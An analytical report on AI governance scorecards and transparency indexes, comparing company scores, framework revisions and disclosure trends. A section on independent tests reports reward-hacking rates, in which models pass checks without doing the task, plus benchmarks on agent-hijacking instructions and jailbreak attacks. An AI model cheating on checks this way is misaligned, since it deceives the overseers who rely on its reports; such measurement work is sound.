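Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), which announced the third edition, reports that the average fell from 58 to 40 and notes that the criteria had changed. Five developers that averaged 62.6 in 2024 were missing from the 2025 edition, and four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5. This change in which companies were scored accounts for about 11 points of the fall.

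The remaining 6 points come from the nine companies that appear in both editions. The table gives their scores, with 2023 scores where they exist.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2024 to 2025 | Who wrote the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | not scored | 64 | 95 | +31 | Company |
| Writer | not scored | 56 | 72 | +16 | Company |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | -2 | Company |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | -5 | Researchers |
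| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | -6 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | -9 | Company |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | -14 | Company |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | -29 | Company |
| Mistral | not scored | 55 | 18 | -37 | Researchers |
| Average of the nine | | 55.3 | 49.2 | -6.1 | |

Seven of the nine companies scored lower in 2025 than in 2024. All nine wrote their own reports in 2024, but Anthropic and Mistral did not in 2025. Among the seven that did so in both years, the average score fell from 56.0 to 54.1. This small change combines large gains at IBM and Writer with large losses at Meta and OpenAI.

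The indicators also changed. Only 9 of the 100 stayed the same, and a company must give more detail to earn a point on some of the revised ones. IBM and Writer gained under the new indicators, so high scores were still possible, but other companies could still have lost points they would have earned under the old ones. Scoring the 2024 answers against the 2025 indicators would show how many.

### Information that companies stopped publishing

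Changes in what the companies wrote are better evidence of withdrawal than changes in their scores. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* compares the answers from the two years and gives several examples:

- In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data, the computing power it had used and the resulting carbon emissions. In 2025 it disclosed none of these.
- OpenAI had named Microsoft Azure as the supplier of the computers that trained GPT-4. It named no supplier for its newer model, o3.
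- OpenAI's documentation for GPT-4 explained how reviewers and automated systems caught people who broke its rules, and what penalties followed. The o3 documentation says much less about enforcement.
- Meta had stated how many chips it used to train Llama 2. For Llama 4 it gave the type of chip and the total hours, but not the number, and it didn't publish a technical report at all.

These companies withheld facts they had previously been willing to publish, and a change in the questions can't explain that. The researchers plausibly link this withholding to AI's shift from a research field to a commercial market. Part of Mistral's fall, however, reflects a change in what it sells, because its 2024 score was for a model with openly released weights and its 2025 score was for a closed one.

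A company can also disclose less detail without lowering its score. AI21 Labs listed 768 chips of one type and 2,048 of another. A year later it reported "about 1,500 processors" and a rough ratio between the types, and the change did not affect its score.

Some companies did become more open about security. Wang and colleagues found that, as of the end of 2024, 11 of 16 companies had published nothing about how they secured their model weights. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies disclosed something about this, and the researchers say the index led some of them to do so. The two projects scored different companies by different standards, so the shares aren't directly comparable. But if a company first disclosed this information in reply to the index's question, that is good evidence that asking had an effect.

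However, only seven of the fourteen developers that wrote reports in 2024 did so again in 2025. Some of the others no longer qualified, because the 2025 edition excluded research collaborations and developers that had released no model that year. But Microsoft, which had scored near the average, declined, and Stability AI didn't reply. One company that declined said this kind of transparency wasn't appropriate for businesses that sell to other businesses, although the three highest scorers all do.

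Refusing also hurt some companies less than others. The researchers compiled reports on xAI and Mistral anyway, and both got very low scores, but Microsoft doesn't appear in the ranking. The theory that silence looks bad depends on readers noticing it, and few readers of a list of 13 companies will think about who is missing.

### Why the largest developers score in the middle

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most capable models. In 2025 they scored between 31 and 46, far below IBM and well above xAI. The researchers think this is because big companies find a very low rank embarrassing but gain little from a very high one.

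The earlier scores give some support to the idea that companies fear being at the bottom but don't care about being at the top. The gap between the highest and lowest of the five companies fell from 42 points in 2023 to 19 in 2024 and 15 in 2025. Amazon climbed from the bottom, while Meta fell from the top and showed no sign of trying to stay there.

One would also expect this pattern if the five companies faced similar risks from disclosure and never thought about their rank. Copyright lawsuits make it risky for them to describe their training data, and details about computing power might help competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic each earned at most 3 of the 34 points for what goes into a model. The same companies have plenty of lawyers and policy staff, and they do much better on questions about usage rules and safeguards, which brings their totals to the middle of the range.

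The cluster isn't very tight either. DeepSeek, which doesn't belong to the forum, scored 32, between OpenAI and Meta. Amazon and Google differ by two points overall but got different results on 18 indicators. Meta differs from each of the other four on about a third of the indicators, so its similar total looks more like a coincidence than the result of a shared policy. The researchers know of no evidence that the forum coordinates its members' disclosures.

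IBM scored 95 and got every point for disclosing what goes into its model, which shows that secrecy was a choice, at least for IBM. It had a commercial reason to disclose, because businesses that build products on a model take on some of its risks, and IBM advertises its models to them as trustworthy. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68, while the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers averaged 30. Amazon is in the first group but scored only 39, so the customers can't be the whole explanation. IBM, with its $10 million model, probably also gave up less by disclosing than the developers of the models thought to have used the most computing power, who are the most secretive about it.

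On balance, the researchers' explanation is reasonable but hard to distinguish from one in which rankings don't matter. The best test is whether the lowest-ranked companies, Mistral and xAI, try to climb, as they should if a low rank hurts them. This can't be checked yet, because the 2025 edition was still the latest in October 2026, when Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reported on it. The next edition will also be harder to interpret, because the European Union now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, with penalties from August 2026, and the researchers expect this to raise scores.

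### Four editions of the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute has graded companies more often, and six of them appear in every edition of its index. The table combines the scores from *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025), *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) and *AI Safety Index Summer 2026 Edition* (2026).

| Company | 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
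|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 (C) | 2.64 (C+) | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 1.32 (D+) | 2.10 (C) | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 (D+) | 1.76 (C-) | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 0.65 (F) | 1.06 (D) | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI | 1.11 (D) | 0.62 (F) | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) |
| xAI | 0.75 (D-) | 1.23 (D) | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | not scored | 0.37 (F) | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) |
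| Alibaba Cloud | not scored | not scored | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) |
| Mistral | not scored | not scored | not scored | 0.33 (F) |
| Average of the six companies in every edition | 1.25 | 1.57 | 1.74 | 1.63 |
| Reviewers | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Indicators | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |

The largest gains came between the first two editions, when five of the six companies rose by 0.21 to 0.78 points. Between those editions, the institute also made its largest cut in indicators, from 42 to 33, and changed some of the reviewers. The companies may well have improved, but the changes in method may also explain some of the gains.

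Later changes are mostly small, and a single reviewer can produce a small change. The institute's rules for the winter 2025 edition allowed as few as three reviewers to grade a domain. If one of three reviewers raises a company's grade in one domain by a full letter, the company's overall score rises by about 0.06. Anthropic's last three scores differ by no more than 0.03. The overall score can also stay almost the same while reviewers' opinions on particular matters change. In winter 2025 Anthropic had the best score in every domain. In summer 2026 OpenAI overtook it in risk assessment, but Anthropic's overall score fell by only 0.01.

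One change in method probably did raise Chinese companies' scores. The first two editions judged these companies largely by norms of self-governance and public documentation that matter less in China, where regulations already address some of the same issues. For winter 2025, the institute gave reviewers a summary of those regulations. DeepSeek's score then rose by 0.65 and Z.ai's by 0.50, while the other five companies gained an average of 0.11. Z.ai had taken some steps of its own, such as letting outside testers publish their results uncensored. But it is unlikely that both Chinese companies happened to improve so much in five months, just as the reviewers learned more about Chinese law.

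Ranks are even less reliable than scores as a sign of progress. Axios reported that Meta had improved from sixth place to fourth in July 2026. Meta's score rose from 1.10 to 1.32, but the company would have come fourth even with its old score, because xAI, Z.ai and DeepSeek had all fallen.

### Who answered the survey

The institute sent companies its 34-question survey for the summer 2025 edition on 28 May and asked for answers by 17 June. OpenAI was among those that replied. The institute sent the same questions for the winter edition on 13 October, and five of the eight companies answered: OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It credited Anthropic and Google DeepMind with becoming more transparent by answering.

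Five companies also answered the summer 2026 survey, though the group had changed. Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek did not respond, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, a story from the news agency AFP. Meta must therefore have answered after skipping the previous survey, while xAI dropped out.

Meta's score rose in that edition and xAI's fell by almost half. Part of both changes could simply reflect whether the companies answered the survey, which has been one of the indicators. In winter 2025 it was one of ten indicators in its domain, and the domain counted for a sixth of the overall score, so with equal weights answering was worth about 0.07 points at most. That is a third of Meta's gain but only a small part of xAI's loss of 0.52. However, the answers are also used as evidence for other indicators, so a company that stops answering may lose credit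 for practices it still has.

Replying to the survey is therefore weak evidence of better governance. It does show that someone at the company thought the grade was worth several hours of staff time. Meta apparently came to think so after the institute publicly told it to complete the survey. The institute gave DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud the same advice, but they did not follow it.

### What companies did with the recommendations

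In each edition since 2025, the institute has recommended ways for companies to raise their scores. Checking whether a company later followed these recommendations is a more specific test than looking at its overall grade. The table tracks some of the recommendations from July 2025.

| Recommendation in July 2025 | What had happened by July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic and Google DeepMind should publish their full whistleblowing policies | Both had shared more details by December 2025, and Anthropic had promised a public version. The July 2026 recommendations to them don't mention the subject. |
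| Meta should publish its full whistleblowing policy | The institute called the quality of the policy reasonable, but said that Meta undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. |
| xAI should strengthen its draft safety framework | xAI published a formal framework with numerical thresholds, but no procedure connected a breach of them to decisions about release. |
| Z.ai should publish the safety framework it had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul | It had not published one. |
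| DeepSeek should develop and publish a safety framework | It had not published one. |
| Every company should publish a first concrete plan for controlling AI as capable as humans | Reviewers judged the existing attempts "entirely inadequate", and no company got more than a C- in that domain. |

Companies were more responsive when the institute asked for a document they already had. Anthropic and Google DeepMind could share their whistleblowing policies with little effort, while a plan for controlling future AI would require research that nobody has finished. The two companies that had no safety framework still had none a year later.

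The whistleblowing case also shows how hard it is to credit an index for a company's changes. In July 2025 OpenAI was the only graded company that had published its full policy, and the Future of Life Institute notes that it did so only after journalists had revealed highly restrictive non-disparagement clauses in the policy. By the time other companies began sharing theirs, the institute's recommendation, OpenAI's example or California's SB-53, which also protects whistleblowers, could each have been enough to prompt them.

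Meta's result shows that a company can have a decent written whistleblowing policy and still punish people for speaking out. The institute caught this only because it scores a company's record on whistleblowing separately from the text of its policy.

### How companies answered their critics

Mistral came last in July 2026, the first time the institute had graded it. The company told AFP that the framework didn't suit its approach to developing models, which it often releases for anyone to download and modify. The objection has some merit, because once a company has released a model's weights, it can't switch the model off or stop users from removing its safeguards. In winter 2025, the institute had urged Meta to be more cautious about releasing weights.

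Openness doesn't explain Mistral's last place, though. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai also release open models, and Z.ai scored more than twice as high as Mistral. Mistral had published no safety framework and didn't answer the survey, despite what Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said were many attempts to reach it. Its objection doesn't fit the transparency index either. Open developers usually do best there on questions about what goes into a model, but Mistral got no points on those questions in 2025, when the model scored was one whose weights it had kept closed.

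Other companies gave reasons for secrecy without rejecting the exercise. Anthropic repeated the same statement, that the information was proprietary, for 27 of the 100 indicators in the 2025 transparency index. Amazon acknowledged not publicly disclosing information for 33 indicators, and Google did so for 30, sometimes adding a specific reason, such as the risk of someone tampering with its training data. A refusal with a stated reason is more informative than a blank because others can dispute the reason.

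A company can also wait for a scorer to stop, and it has less reason to improve if it doubts there will be another score. Zach Stein-Perlman ran AI Lab Watch, a scorecard of what AI companies do to prevent catastrophic risks. According to the winter 2025 edition of the AI Safety Index, he last updated the scorecard on 15 September 2025 and his companion site on companies' safety claims two weeks earlier. SaferAI had updated its ratings of safety frameworks in October.

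When one scorecard ends, others that rely on it are affected. The institute used AI Lab Watch's record of companies' safety research as evidence for its grades, and had to add the research published since that record was last updated. It also uses SaferAI's criteria for judging safety frameworks. When these scorers agree about a company, they are partly relying on the same work.

### What a record without a comparison group can show

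Some effects of an index can be shown without a comparison group. The developers disclosed those 233 pieces of information in 2024 when the researchers asked for them, and much of it first appeared in reports that the researchers published. Those reports would probably not have existed without the index. A before-and-after record is also enough to show that a company has withdrawn information, as OpenAI did with the name of its computer supplier.

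The record can't show whether scoring made the companies safer, more careful or even more open overall, because new laws, new models and fiercer competition arrived during the same three years. A flat score doesn't prove that scoring failed either, since Anthropic might have become less careful if nobody had been grading it.

Bommasani and colleagues describe an audit of facial recognition software that had a comparison group. In 2017 researchers tested systems from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii and found them much less accurate for some demographic groups than for others. When Raji and Buolamwini retested them a year later, the gaps had shrunk considerably. They also tested systems from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, and found gaps about as large as those the first three companies had started with. If the whole industry had been improving anyway,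 Amazon and Kairos should have improved too. Five companies is a small sample, but this is far better evidence that a public audit changed a product than anything in the AI governance indexes.

The transparency index also includes newcomers, but comparing them with previously scored companies gives contradictory results. In 2024 the six newcomers averaged 57.5, only about a point less than the eight developers scored before, which suggests that earlier scoring made little difference. In 2025 the four newcomers averaged 21.5, against 49.2 for the previously scored companies, which suggests that it made a very large difference. The most likely explanation is that all six newcomers in 2024 had volunteered to write reports and could read the published indicators before they began, whereas none of the four in 2025 wrote a report.

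A scorer could create a better comparison by picking a random half of the indicators on which each company got no point, sending the company detailed advice about those, and checking a year later whether it had improved more on them than on the other half. The full list of indicators would still be public, so this would measure the effect of asking a company directly, not of publishing its score.

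## Published claims compared with commitments and test results

Someone still has to compare a company's answers to a scorer's questions with what the company promised and how its models behave. Most researchers who have tried this had only the companies' own documents, so a bad result may reflect poor conduct or just poor disclosure.

### The White House commitments

In 2023 fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The commitments included testing their models for dangerous abilities, protecting their model weights and rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Wang and colleagues turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83% (25 of 30 points), and Apple scored lowest, at 13%.

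The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74% against 41% for the other ten companies. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that signed that September. Two extra months can't explain much of that gap, since both groups had over 15 months to publish something. More likely, the early signers were already doing more of what the White House asked.

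The lowest average score, 17%, was for protecting model weights. (One passage of the study gives 22.9%, but only 17% fits the company scores.) The score measures published evidence of security, so a low score doesn't show that the weights were poorly protected. Poor protection would be alarming, because anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the company's safeguards. But only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so a company could keep the other seven in full and still score zero on them. Companies may also have security reasons not to disclose how they protect their weights.

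A company may also score zero because the researchers missed a document or because the commitment doesn't suit it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the commitment on model weights makes little sense for companies that largely don't develop models.

Some of the silence was probably deliberate. At least one company met each of the three indicators on weights, so companies can evidently disclose something about them without giving away their defences.

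Awarded points can be as misleading as zeros. The highest average, 92%, was for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but half of the companies got those points because they made no models that produce either. Companies without their own models, by contrast, could lose points for promises that didn't apply to them. Without the labelling indicators, the overall average falls to about 47%. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

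Much of the trouble comes from how the promises are worded. Companies committed to "advancing privacy", for example, and it is hard to say what would break that promise. The two scorers initially agreed on 76% of their decisions, compared with 85% for the first transparency index. I interpret the 53% as the share of promises for which a company had published evidence of at least a modest effort.

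### What safety frameworks commit companies to

Safety frameworks are longer and more specific than the White House commitments, but Stelling and colleagues still gave them low scores. The median score for the twelve frameworks was 18%, and the highest was 34%. A company that adopted every competitor's best practice could score 54%.

The frameworks are weakest on some basic matters. Nine of the twelve scored zero on looking for kinds of risk the company hasn't thought of, and the other three scored at most 10%. None reached 25% for stating, in terms an outsider could check, how much risk the company would accept. For instance, a company may promise to prevent "severe" harm without saying what would count as severe. The median score for measures against losing control of a model was 6%.

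On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five leading developers. This may mean that the leaders could learn from smaller companies, or that ambitious promises are easy to make for a company that doesn't expect to build a dangerous model soon. G42, from the United Arab Emirates, came third with 24%, and scored 90% on outside audits because it promised one every year. SaferAI discloses that it contributed to G42's framework, so I would put less weight on that result.

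The scorers all take the documents at face value. xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results, but it released its Grok 4 model without a model card. A scorer who reads only the framework gives xAI credit for the promise without learning that the company broke it. The Future of Life Institute's index has the same problem, because the institute can't verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

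### How revisions weakened the commitments

xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks while SaferAI was assessing them, which let the researchers compare the wording before and after.

| Company and subject | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, outside testing of safeguards | Committed to it | Only says it "may" give outside testers unredacted versions of its publications |
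| xAI, contacting law enforcement | Would notify immediately | "May" notify |
| Google DeepMind, AI that speeds up AI research | Gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example of the danger level | Refers to "substantially" accelerating progress, with no figure |
| Google DeepMind, monitoring after release | Listed what it would monitor, including misuse incidents | Mentions monitoring only in general terms |
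| Google DeepMind, internal oversight | Named three councils | Refers to an "appropriate governance function" |
| Google DeepMind, competitors | No provision | Can justify a release by how little risk it adds compared with competitors' models |

xAI's final version has some numerical thresholds, but it dropped specific capability thresholds that had appeared in the draft. It came out in August 2025, a month after Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability. That timing looks bad, though it doesn't prove why xAI made the change.

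A weaker document doesn't always mean weaker practice, because a company may have discovered that a threshold measured the wrong thing or moved the detail into an internal manual. But neither company clearly justified its changes, so outsiders can't tell whether the companies had learned something or lowered their standards.

In February 2026 Anthropic published a third version of its framework and explained at length why it had removed its promise to pause even if its competitors carried on. SaferAI had scored the previous version, so Anthropic's 34% doesn't reflect the change.

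According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped their pause pledges by July 2026. Anthropic now promises only to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do, and OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors. The institute concluded that Google DeepMind had in effect voided its earlier pledge. These three companies and Anthropic are the four highest-graded in the index. If each will pause only when the others do, their pledges may never require any of them to pause.

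### Whether scoring affected the retreat

Public scoring plainly didn't prevent the retreat. It may still have slowed it, and it may also have made it worse.

Anthropic's long explanation is weak evidence that scrutiny matters. A company that expects criticism has a reason to explain itself, but Anthropic might have done so anyway.

Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B- between the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 and July 2026 editions, even though the company had dropped its most demanding pledge. OpenAI's grade stayed at C+, and Google DeepMind's fell from C+ to C. The grade covers the whole framework, and reviewers praised Anthropic's for its detailed definitions and its provision for outside reviews. Those strengths seem to have outweighed the lost pledge. But a company following these grades would learn that it can drop its most demanding pledge and still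 receive a higher grade.

SaferAI's method gives companies an incentive to make firm commitments, because it marks down phrases such as "we may consider". xAI and Google DeepMind still made the revisions, which lowered their scores on several criteria. It seems more likely that scoring failed to deter them from weakening their commitments than that it encouraged them to. The threat of fines in California may be a stronger influence, since it makes a firm promise riskier to publish than a vague one.

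Better evidence could separate these explanations:

- If scoring deters retreat, companies should keep more of the commitments that indexes score than of similar ones that nobody scores. Companies outside the indexes should also retreat further.
- If scoring makes no difference, scored and unscored commitments should weaken at about the same rate, and the timing should follow competitors' releases or new laws.
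- If scoring encourages retreat, companies should delete the promises they are closest to breaking, particularly after someone has caught them breaking one. xAI's thresholds fit this pattern, but so would a company worried only about lawsuits.

Testimony from the people who drafted the revisions would be more useful than Max Tegmark's remark to Axios about internal discussions, since an effect on discussions could push policy in either direction. A cleaner test is already under way. In July, the institute recommended that Anthropic and Google DeepMind reverse their retreats. If either did so without a new law or a deal with competitors, that would be decent evidence that public criticism works.

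### What large companies disclose about AI risks

Most organisations that use AI don't appear in any of these indexes. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examines what such companies tell the public about AI risks. It covers 200 of the world's largest listed companies: the top 100 by market value and a random 100 from the next 900. The researchers searched 539 documents, including an annual report from every company, for any acknowledgement of 24 AI risks. A language model classified the passages, and people checked the result for every company and risk.

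To count as acknowledging a risk, a company only had to recognise that it existed, not describe any response. Even so, 32% of the top 100 companies acknowledged no AI risk. The researchers estimate that 62% of the top 1,000 acknowledged none, with a margin of error from 54% to 70%.

Companies also tended to mention familiar risks. Five of the 24 risks, including discrimination, fraud and loss of privacy, made up more than half of all acknowledgements. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Saeri and colleagues compared the disclosures with the judgements of 272 experts on AI risk. Companies in sectors that the experts considered extremely vulnerable to a risk usually didn't mention that risk.

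As with the White House study, companies may have good practices that they haven't published. The researchers emailed 178 of the companies to ask for corrections or missing documents, and 16 replied. The sample also leaves out several leading AI developers because they weren't listed on a stock exchange.

Companies that mention AI risk often say little about it. Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, used a language model to classify passages in 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 companies listed in the UK. The share of reports that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025. Only 4.3% of the 2025 reports got the highest rating for substance, which requires a specific mechanism and concrete measures, such as money set aside to make particular systems comply with a law.

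Scoring reports on whether they mentioned AI risk would have shown a fifteenfold improvement in five years. The 4.3% figure is probably a little low, because each report got the rating given to most of its passages, so one good paragraph among several vague ones didn't count. The check on the classifier's accuracy also used only 474 passages, labelled by one person.

Only seven of the 9,821 reports described harm that AI had caused. Few incidents are big enough to matter to shareholders, so annual reports are a poor place to look for them. But the low count is also consistent with companies being reluctant to disclose bad news.

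Compulsory disclosure has sometimes done more than this. Saeri and colleagues cite research on a rule that made listed British companies report their greenhouse gas emissions, after which those companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to European peers. Investors can compare emissions figures from year to year, but they can't do the same with a paragraph about AI risk, so a similar rule for AI would need to specify what companies must count.

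### Independent tests of model behaviour

Testing a model provides evidence that does not depend on what its developer writes. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that developers of the most capable models rarely report results on responsible-AI benchmarks. Several outside groups now run their own tests and publish the results.

Gray Swan (2026), an AI security company, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December 2026 with 17 benchmarks covering dangers such as help with chemical weapons and hidden instructions that hijack an AI agent. One benchmark measures reward hacking, a form of gaming by a model instead of a company, in which the model satisfies the check on its work without doing the task. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate across 25 scenarios, at 0.8%, while Anthropic's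 Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both cheated 4.1% of the time. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated 50.9% of the time. Gray Swan says developers should aim for almost zero because agents get many chances to cheat every day.

A nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, got a different order in October. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Opus 5.5 had the lowest cheating rate on the center's CheatBench, 11%. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 came next at 39%, so any OpenAI model in that ranking must have cheated more often than Meta's. The two groups may have tested different OpenAI models, but both tested Opus 5.5, and its rate in one ranking is nearly three times its rate in the other. A cheating rate evidently depends a lot on which opportunities to cheat the tester sets up.

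The testers' own interests also matter. Gray Swan funds its own public tests, controls what it publishes and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. But it also sells security services to the companies it ranks, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, an article in Bosnian. Its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. There is no sign that this affected OpenAI's first place, and Gray Swan releases its results for others to examine.

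The Artificial Analysis Safety Index, released the same day, measures something narrower. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that the index combines five sets of tests of whether models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Counting only refusals would give the top score to a model that refused everything, so the index averages both rates and gives refusals more weight. If, for illustration, refusals counted double in a simple average, a model that refused every request would score 67, and one that handled 90% of each kind correctly would score 90.

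The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, which industry partners identified as the ones of most concern. It leaves out matters of judgement such as bias and manipulation. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* reports that the two companies wrote the risk categories behind the index. Both know a lot about what business customers fear, but they also develop their own models and so have an interest in which harms the index counts.

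Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, but tests open models without the extra filters a company might add. This fairly reflects what a determined attacker could use, but a business that adds its own filters to an open model may get better results than the index suggests. Open models also did worst on Gray Swan's tracker (Whitehead, 2026, *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*).

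### Companies' own dashboards

Companies also publish test results on their own dashboards. OpenAI's Safety Evaluations Hub, which opened in May 2025, showed how well the company's models refused prohibited requests, resisted attempts to bypass their safeguards, avoided factual errors, and followed a developer's instructions over a user's when the two conflicted. Anthropic's Transparency Hub, which opened in February 2025, summarises tests of its models and also counts company actions such as account bans and reports of child sexual abuse material.

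Each company chooses its own measures. OpenAI said at the launch that it was sharing only a subset of its safety results and would change its tests as models outgrew them. Replacing a test that every model passes is reasonable, because the test is no longer informative. But being free to change tests also lets a company drop a measure just as the results start to look bad, and outsiders would struggle to tell why it was dropped. Counts of banned accounts are also ambiguous, since a rise could mean more abuse or better detection.

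OpenAI promised to update its hub with major model releases, while Anthropic reports its enforcement figures by half-year, so Anthropic's figures are always somewhat out of date. The simplest way to check either page is to see whether it includes the model that the company currently sells, because a customer can learn little about that model from results for last year's.

### Whether governance scores predict behaviour

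If governance scores measure something useful, companies with better scores should tend to have better-behaved models. The table compares the AI Safety Index's July 2026 grades with the two sets of cheating rates.

| Company | Safety framework | Current harms | Gray Swan cheating rate | CheatBench cheating rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | B- | 4.1% (Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5) | 11% (Opus 5.5) |
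| OpenAI | C+ | C | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | – |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon), 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | 75% |
| Meta | C- | D- | – | 39% (Muse Spark 1.3) |
| xAI | D | F | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) | 78% |
| Z.ai | D- | C- | – | – |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | C- | – | – |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | – | 75% |
| Mistral | F | F | – | – |

The grades for safety frameworks and current harms have a rank correlation of about 0.74 across the nine companies, which would rarely happen by chance. But almost all of it comes from the gap between the top three companies and the rest. Among the other six, the correlation is about 0.06. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai have no safety framework but got better grades for current harms than Meta and xAI, which both have one. The current harms grade also covers incidents, privacy and military work as well as model behaviour, and reviewers from the same panel graded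 both domains.

The cheating rates come from separate testers, but only four of the graded companies have an exact Gray Swan figure here. The rank correlation between framework grades and honesty is 0.8 with Gemini 4 Neon as Google's model and 0.6 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Four companies can be ordered in only 24 ways, and four of those give a correlation of at least 0.8, so a result that high would occur by chance one time in six.

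Companies with similar grades can also have models that behave very differently. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that attacks by the nonprofit FAR.AI unlocked whole categories of dangerous requests on models from Google and xAI, but not on those from Anthropic or OpenAI. Yet that month the AI Safety Index gave OpenAI and Google DeepMind the same overall letter grade, a C.

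Testing more models wouldn't solve the problem of having too few companies to compare. The Artificial Analysis index listed 56 models at its launch, but models from one company share the same governance, so they count as one case. Company wealth also confounds the comparison, because a rich company can afford both a policy team to write a good framework and a research team to make its models safer. The framework might then predict good behaviour without causing it. To show that governance made the difference, researchers would need to know which releases a company delayed or changed because of its own rules, and companies seldom publish that.

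## What reporting organisations and readers say about scoring

Outsiders seldom learn whether a governance document changed a company's decision, but researchers can ask the people who write and read such documents. Much of this evidence comes from an unscored public reporting scheme that grew out of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 group of large democracies began at its 2023 summit in Japan. Many of the participating companies want the scheme to remain unscored.

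### The Hiroshima reporting framework

In late 2023 the G7 countries adopted a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Its eleven actions include testing systems for risks, sharing information about incidents and protecting personal data. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, turned the code into a questionnaire and launched it in February 2025. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Mistral and SaferAI helped shape the questionnaire.

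The first version had 39 questions under seven themes. The examples in the table come from the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*.

| Theme | Questions | Example of what an organisation describes |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying and evaluating risks | 8 | How it defines types of risk, including "unreasonable risks" |
| Managing risks and securing information | 8 | How it limits access to model weights |
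| Transparency about advanced AI systems | 5 | What it publishes about a system's abilities and limits |
| Governance and incident management | 8 | How it trains staff in its risk policies |
| Identifying AI-generated content | 2 | Whether it labels or watermarks what its systems produce |
| Research and investment in safety | 4 | Which safety research it funds |
| Human and global interests | 4 | Which digital literacy programmes it supports |

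Organisations answered almost every question in free text, with no length limit. Their descriptions of programmes for detecting insider threats, for example, were not scored, whereas Wang and colleagues scored such programmes as a yes-or-no indicator.

The OECD publishes each report in full under the organisation's name. According to its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check that the organisation is in an eligible country, has answered every question and has supplied working links. They don't check whether the answers are true. The OECD can remove an organisation whose conduct doesn't match its report, but someone else would first have to notice the mismatch.

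Version 2.0 replaced the original questionnaire in May 2026. It keeps the seven themes but changes some questions. Organisations now select some answers from a list and write others, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Each organisation also states whether it develops models, builds applications or deploys AI systems, so it can focus on the questions relevant to its role. The OECD (2026) hoped this simpler format would attract more small and medium-sized companies.

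Some companies evidently don't report to the OECD even though the reports aren't scored. The first round produced 25 reports. By 19 November 2026, the OECD had published 35 more that year, 16 from organisations that had reported before and 19 from newcomers. Nine of the original 25, including Amazon and SoftBank, had not filed again. More than 50 organisations had pledged in May to use version 2.0, but fewer than half of them had filed. Mistral, which the Future of Life Institute ranked last in July, was among those yet to file.

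### Why companies took part and what it cost

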